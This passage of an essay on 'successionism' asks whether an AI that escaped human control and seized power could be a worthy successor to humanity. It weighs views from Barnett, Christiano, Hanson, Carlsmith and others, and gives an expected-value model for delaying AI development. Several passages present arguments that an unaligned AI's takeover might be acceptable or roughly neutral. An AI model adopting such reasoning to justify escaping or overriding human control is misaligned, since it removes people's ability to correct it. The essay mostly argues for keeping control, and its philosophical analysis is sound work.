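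VanRullen admits that both premises are unproven. An AI that had seized power might also be less like a chatbot than the AIs he has in mind. If it had spent years running factories and steering robots, it would have linked many words to sights and actions. He considers this grounding necessary for consciousness, but doesn't claim it is enough.

The takeover itself might be evidence about whether the AI is conscious, and VanRullen describes two possibilities that point in opposite directions. If advanced reasoning requires consciousness, an AI clever enough to defeat us would probably be conscious. But if conscious AIs would feel empathy for humans and be reluctant to hurt us, an AI that had just hurt a great many of us is more likely to feel nothing. The second inference is weak, because conscious people have conquered and massacred each other throughout history. The first is stronger if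 its premise is true, but nobody has shown that advanced reasoning requires consciousness.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he points out that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose at least twice on one planet, it probably doesn't depend on a rare accident. This is decent evidence about animals, but weaker evidence about a mind with no nerve cells and no body to keep alive, because octopuses and humans have both.

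Hanson writes in *AI is Acceleration* that we have "some priors, but almost no data" about which physical systems are conscious. He thinks this uncertainty has always made it risky for people to change their brains or bodies, and that AI makes the risk more pressing. An AI that seized power would also leave us no time to find out which systems are conscious, whereas the delay Faggella supports would allow for decades of research first.

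Even a conscious AI might have a terrible inner life, or create others that do. Pain evolved in animals because it steers behaviour well. An AI indifferent to suffering could build billions of workers that felt pain, if that were the most efficient way to make them work well.

### Whether its goals would be worth having

Whether an escaped AI would meet the conditions probably depends more on what it wants than on what it feels. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separates these questions because he worries that kind people will confuse them. We should care about a conscious AI's welfare, but that doesn't mean we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. A single conscious ruler could fill the galaxy with factories in which nobody felt anything, and its own satisfaction would then be a tiny amount of value in a galaxy that was otherwise wasted.

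Barnett thinks the goals of an AI that escaped control would probably be better than people fear. He takes the perspective of a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible and doesn't mind who has it. On this view, conscious AIs getting what they want counts just as much as humans getting what they want.

One worry is that the AI will want something silly, like paperclips. Barnett replies that humans want silly things too. He doesn't see why a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is worthier than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, and he thinks the person and the AI might both enjoy getting what they wanted. He also doubts that an AI's goals would be so strange, since companies train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable.

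He then argues that humans set a low standard anyway. Few people are utilitarians, and most would use their share of the universe to make themselves and their families comfortable. Humans also breed conscious animals mainly to eat them. An AI that cared less about preserving wilderness, for example, might allow more happy minds to exist than we would. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences has unclear value and might be roughly neutral.

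His wristwatch example depends on the AI enjoying its paperclips, so it assumes that the AI has met the first condition. Barnett mentions that one could avoid this assumption by counting satisfied preferences as valuable even if nobody experiences the satisfaction. But few conditional successionists could accept that view, because it would make a paperclip maximizer that felt nothing an excellent successor. The maximizer would have one very strong preference and would satisfy it more fully as it made more paperclips.

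Christiano disagrees about the goals themselves. He thinks people who trust AIs to want interesting things, such as making strange new art as they spread through space, are picturing the children we raise, when they could just as accurately picture the corporations we create. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising profit, or some distorted descendant of profit that no longer serves any purpose. He thinks that might have value, but that it certainly isn't obvious.

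Barnett quotes this passage and answers that his optimism comes from thinking about how companies actually train AIs, not from thinking about children. This is a fair reply to the charge of sentimentality, but training on human writing mainly gives an AI knowledge of our values. A con man also understands kindness well, and he uses that understanding to find victims. Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, and the AI in question is by definition one whose training went wrong.

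In the discussion below Barnett's essay, a reader called Rohin made the opposing case with numbers. Rohin assumed a million possible sets of values, all of which use roughly human moral concepts. Humanity has a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI that weighs each of humanity's values equally would give yours a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI that draws S sets at random from the million has an S in 1,000,000 chance of including yours, and would then give them a weight of 1 in S. The weight you can expect is therefore 1 in 1,000,000, whatever S is. By this reckoning, a utilitarian does a thousand times better with the aligned AI, even though most humans aren't utilitarians.

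Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make us dread our grandchildren. The next generation of humans will also have new values, and utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Rohin answered that he would worry if future people believed in glory and slavery, but that he shares far more background with them than with an unaligned AI.

The calculation also assumes that the AI's values are independent of ours. Barnett would deny this, since the AI learned from us. The right figure is probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, but it depends on how much an AI trained on human writing comes to care about what humans care about, which nobody knows.

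A second reader, Ryan, objected to Barnett that someone who deliberately used computers to create wonderful lives could produce far more value per machine than an economy produces by accident. He concluded that the most important factor is how much of the universe goes to people or AIs who are trying to do good, and he expects thoughtful humans to agree with him about what is good more often than AIs would. Barnett replied that a selfish AI that made itself extremely happy would create just as much value as an altruist who made somebody else happy. That's true, but an altruist could create trillions of others, which a selfish AI has no reason to do.

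### Whether it would carry on anything human

At the drinks after Faggella's New York symposium, a researcher was content that AIs had learned from human text. Hanson, who holds that AIs are literally our descendants, develops that thought much further. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" for whatever shapes our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of our genes in this sense have been in our culture instead of our DNA. People are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, because they want AIs that fit into human life. When those AIs help to build better ones, they will tend to pass these traits on. Hanson concludes that natural selection gives us no reason to fight them.

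He compares fear of AI to an argument for never letting anyone leave Earth. On that argument, space is so much bigger that people living there would eventually outnumber us and might even kill everyone on Earth. He thinks it would be a mistake to take Earth's side against them in advance, because they don't exist yet and would be our own descendants. A cautious reader might still want to know whether the first colonists were planning to attack Earth.

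So why do people fear AIs more than they fear future humans? Part of the answer, Hanson suggests in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), is prejudice against metal minds, and part is "simply fear of change". In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues from three assumptions that our descendants would alarm us even if nobody built AI:

1. Human culture can take very different forms.
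2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy.
3. That speed will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

If he is right, our human descendants will soon be more powerful than us and have values we would hardly recognise, so they will be misaligned too. It would then be unfair to reject an AI for failing to continue our values, since our great-grandchildren would also fail to do so.

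The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined this argument with some sympathy. He points out that the people most afraid of AI don't usually object to its being made of silicon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, is willing to care about the welfare of a digital mind. Carlsmith also notes that fear of someone different isn't always prejudice. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, you have good reason to keep him away from power.

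Carlsmith also thinks Hanson draws his conclusion too quickly. Companies will certainly train AIs to do human jobs, but an AI can work well in an office without sharing its coworkers' values. Hanson expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain humans. They restrain humans partly because no one person could defeat everyone else, so they may not restrain AIs that control most of the weapons, and they have already failed if an AI has seized power.

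Hanson's defenders sometimes add that AIs won't unite against us, any more than clever people unite against everyone else. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which all AIs act together, but it's less reassuring once one AI, or a group of them, has taken over.

Carlsmith makes his best point while granting Hanson nearly everything. He argues that even if humans would drift, without any AI, until their descendants cared only about something like paperclips, that would be no reason to stop worrying about AI. Someone who wants the future to contain anything of value should then try harder to shape the values of *both* humans and AIs.

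Hanson likes to ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in place. Carlsmith agrees that we are, but replies that nearly everybody is glad of the process that gave them their values. Beings that loved suffering would also be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad if they fully understood us. Perhaps Aristotle, after a long talk, would agree that he had been wrong about slavery. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed, so he can't easily claim that Aristotle would be persuaded. If the Greeks would have been horrified however well they understood us, it's hard to see why we should copy their failure to control the future.

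Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, because he shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling people who come later. It would be wrong for a parent to choose every belief a child will ever hold, even if the beliefs were good. But preventing a child from becoming a murderer isn't tyranny, and the escaped AI has done far worse than disagree with the people who made it.

Hanson (2025) returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarises the book as arguing that nobody can predict what an AI will want once it grows powerful, and that joy is so rare among possible minds that training is very unlikely to produce it. He answers that this argument would also imply that any descendants who changed through training or natural selection would be joyless and would kill everyone weaker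 than themselves. He thinks it more likely that joy is common, that a mind's training is some evidence of what it will want, and that people will have a long time to respond to how AIs behave.

The book's defenders can reply that humans who enjoy life tend to raise others who enjoy it, and do so on purpose. Most random ways of putting iron together don't make a working engine, yet engineers can change an engine's design without ruining it. Hanson responded by asking why deliberate, knowledgeable changes should be easier to make in humans than in AIs. That's a good question about AIs that people can still change, but it doesn't help with one that has escaped, because its makers can no longer change it and the long period of responding to its behaviour is over.

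It is unclear whether Hanson has a condition of his own. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, paraphrases a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson whether he was just fine with anything. He replied that he was only trying to see whether they agreed that human values could change to any degree, and that they could then ask what to do about it. He didn't say he would accept every successor, but he didn't name one he would reject either. The title of Faggella's interview with him, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, sounds like a condition, although Faggella probably chose the words. A paperclip maximizer that had outwitted all of humanity would be extremely adaptive, so it would meet that condition.

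The AI would probably carry on something human, since it would know our languages, our science and much of our humor. That may be enough for a successionist who wants our knowledge to survive, but not necessarily for one who wants somebody to go on caring about what we cared about.

### Replacement as a plan and as insurance

Some philosophers have defended replacement in academic journals, where they have more room to state conditions than on a podcast. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller argued that we have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future beings if doing so requires a fairly small sacrifice from us. He assumed that people would be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they chose. He concluded that we should then bring about our own extinction so that the planet's resources could support beings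 with better lives.

Although Shiller's conclusion is as radical as anything Page or Land said, an escaped AI would meet almost none of Shiller's conditions. Nobody chose its traits, its takeover would do enormous harm to people alive at the time, and it might not have a good life or any experiences at all. Shiller's argument relies on a degree of control over AI that its builders would have lost.

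Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça take a more modest position in a 2024 article. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and propose AI successors as insurance in case runaway climate change or a pandemic wipes us out. In his response, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler discusses the case where an AI itself causes the extinction. According to Erler, they suggest that a superintelligence that wiped out humanity might, depending on its characteristics, be a reasonably satisfactory successor, though not an ideal one.

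Erler thinks it conceivable but unlikely that an AI that escaped human control would meet the conditions. In the usual scenarios, people build a powerful AI as a tool and give it a goal, which it pursues in a way they never imagined. For instance, an AI told to cure cancer might infect everyone with it to find a cure as fast as possible. Because its makers never tried to give it a life worth living, there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça hope for, though it could have acquired them by accident.

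Lavazza and Vilaça's plan to keep successors in reserve could also fail because a rogue AI would probably try to take as much computing power as it could, including what the successors were using. They reply that a network of successors might be strong enough to resist it. Erler points out that a network that strong should also have been able to save the humans.

Erler also considers whether we might survive inside successors that feel nothing. Some philosophers think a person lives on as long as enough of their memories, beliefs and desires do. If a machine could have those without experience, people could in theory outlast human extinction as unconscious programs. Erler doubts that this would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, writing novels or playing brilliant chess without being aware of it. Probably hardly anyone would.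 Continuity with humanity seems worth little unless the successor is also conscious, so the escaped AI can't make up for failing the first condition by doing well on the third.

### When it makes sense to wait

A conditional successionist can't be sure that an AI that escaped human control would be worthless, since it might be conscious, curious and even kind. They then have to decide whether to wait for a better successor, given that a catastrophe in the meantime could prevent there being any successor.

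Let p be the chance that a successor is worthy if nobody takes special care over what it is like. Let q be the chance after further work, and let r be the risk that the delay leaves no successor. If a worthy successor is all that matters, and we ignore every other cost, waiting is better when

q(1 − r) > p

If p = 0.3, q = 0.6 and r = 0.1, waiting gives a 0.54 chance of a worthy successor and going ahead gives 0.3. The values of p, q and r are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A large enough change in any one of them would reverse the result.

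| What changes | p | q | r | Chance if we wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | Wait |
| Delay is much riskier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.27 | Go ahead |
| Further work achieves little | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.29 | Go ahead |
| An unguided AI is usually worthy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | Go ahead |

If only one of the numbers changes, going ahead becomes better than waiting when r rises above 0.5, q falls below about 0.33, or p rises above 0.54. The more the work improves the chance of a worthy successor, the more risk is worth accepting. If it doubles that chance from 0.3 to 0.6, waiting is better unless the risk is above 0.5. If it raises the chance only to 0.32, a risk of about 0.06 cancels the benefit. If it doesn't raise the chance at all, so that q equals p, even a tiny risk is a reason to go ahead.

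That last case is close to what Barnett believes about total utilitarians, since he doubts that alignment makes the future much better by their standards. Christiano's guess is less favourable to going ahead. He estimated that an unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, though he said that more thought could lower this to nothing or raise it above 90%. Someone certain that an aligned AI would be worthy could put q at 1 and use his figure for p. Waiting for alignment would then be worth a risk of up to 75% if p is 25%, but only up to 10% if p is 90%. The answer therefore depends heavily on a question that very few people have studied, which is why Christiano once called it his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy.

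The calculation treats a worthless successor as no worse than none, which may be too generous. Suppose a worthy AI counts as 1, an empty universe as 0, and an unworthy AI as −0.5 because of the suffering it would create. Going ahead is then worth 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.36. Going ahead would be worse than an empty universe, so even a large risk from delay would be no reason to hurry.

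It also leaves out people who are alive today. Barnett thinks AI could make them much richer and help them live much longer, so more of them will die with each year of delay. He considers delay a mistake for anyone who cares mainly about the present generation, unless the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is above about one in three. He bases this partly on the economist Chad Jones's models, in which a risk that high is acceptable under some assumptions but only a far lower one is under others. But Barnett also thinks aligning AI is clearly valuable for these people, and by that standard an AI that killed them all would be a catastrophe whatever it did with the galaxy afterwards.

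Christiano prefers an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. Humans who kept control could think for another thousand years and still hand over the universe if that seemed right, but they couldn't take back control once they had lost it. In reply to a similar argument, Barnett said that delay isn't neutral, because everyone alive now will die and the next generation will replace them anyway. He's right that waiting doesn't keep things exactly as they are. But our grandchildren could still decide to build a successor, which nobody could do under an AI that had taken over and wouldn't give up control.

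So anyone who wants a worthy successor has a reason to care about how people shape AI's goals, and to regard an escape as a failure even if it might turn out well. They needn't want those goals to serve humans. Faggella would presumably aim for a mind that kept finding new things to value, and he might think an AI that obeyed us forever wasted its abilities. But he would need much the same skill as someone building an obedient AI, because both have to give an AI the goals they intend and check that it has them.
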